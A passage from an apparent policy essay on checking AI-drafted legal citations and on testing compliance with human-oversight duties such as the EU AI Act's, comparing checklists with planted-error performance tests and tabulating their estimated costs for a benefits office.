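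Their other main proposal is free access to all court opinions in their official form, with page numbers. Commercial databases can charge up to $100 a query, and the federal courts' own system charges by the page. Canada has a free database, CanLII, that covers every jurisdiction, so a tribunal there could say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII does not allow automated access by AI agents, so free software cannot use it to check citations in bulk.

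Screening would reduce the number of invented cases that reach a judge, but it could make careless work harder to spot. An invented case is the clearest sign that nobody read the authorities. If the court's software flags it and the filer deletes it, the rest of the brief may still misdescribe real cases, and the judge will no longer see that warning. A court could avoid this by recording what the software found and showing it to the judge.

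### Checklists or performance tests?

Planted errors could also help determine whether an organisation has met a legal duty of human oversight, such as the one in the EU's AI Act. The Act sets no acceptable miss rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance.

An inspector using a checklist confirms, for example, that the system has a stop button and that someone has told the overseer about automation bias. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation could tick every box even if its overseer catches no errors. A performance test has overseers work with the system for a set period and measures how often they notice wrong outputs and correctly overrule them. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using a performance test where the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn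 that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, because organisations can always justify their choices afterwards.

They describe performance tests as resource-intensive but do not estimate their cost. A rough estimate is possible for a benefits office that wants to know its officials' overall miss rate to within ten percentage points either way. If the true rate is near 50%, which requires the largest sample, the office needs about 96 planted errors. The table uses invented figures of 15 minutes to review a case and $50 for an hour of an official's time.

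| Share of test cases with a planted error | Cases to review | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 192 | 48 | $2,400 |
| 10% | 960 | 240 | $12,000 |
| 2% | 4,800 | 1,200 | $60,000 |

The cheapest test would probably overstate how well officials catch errors, because people catch more errors when errors are common. The most realistic test costs 25 times as much. Testing ten officials separately would multiply the cost of any of these tests by ten, and the office would also have to pay someone to design the cases. It might need to repeat the test whenever the AI system or the staff changed.

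Some errors have no agreed answer to test against. A claimant's income has a correct figure, but experts disagree about what makes a set of decisions fair, so a miss rate for unfair decisions would depend on whose definition the test used.

Planting errors in the office's ordinary cases would avoid most of the extra work, since officials would be reviewing them anyway. The office would have to make sure it never decided a real person's claim based on a planted error.
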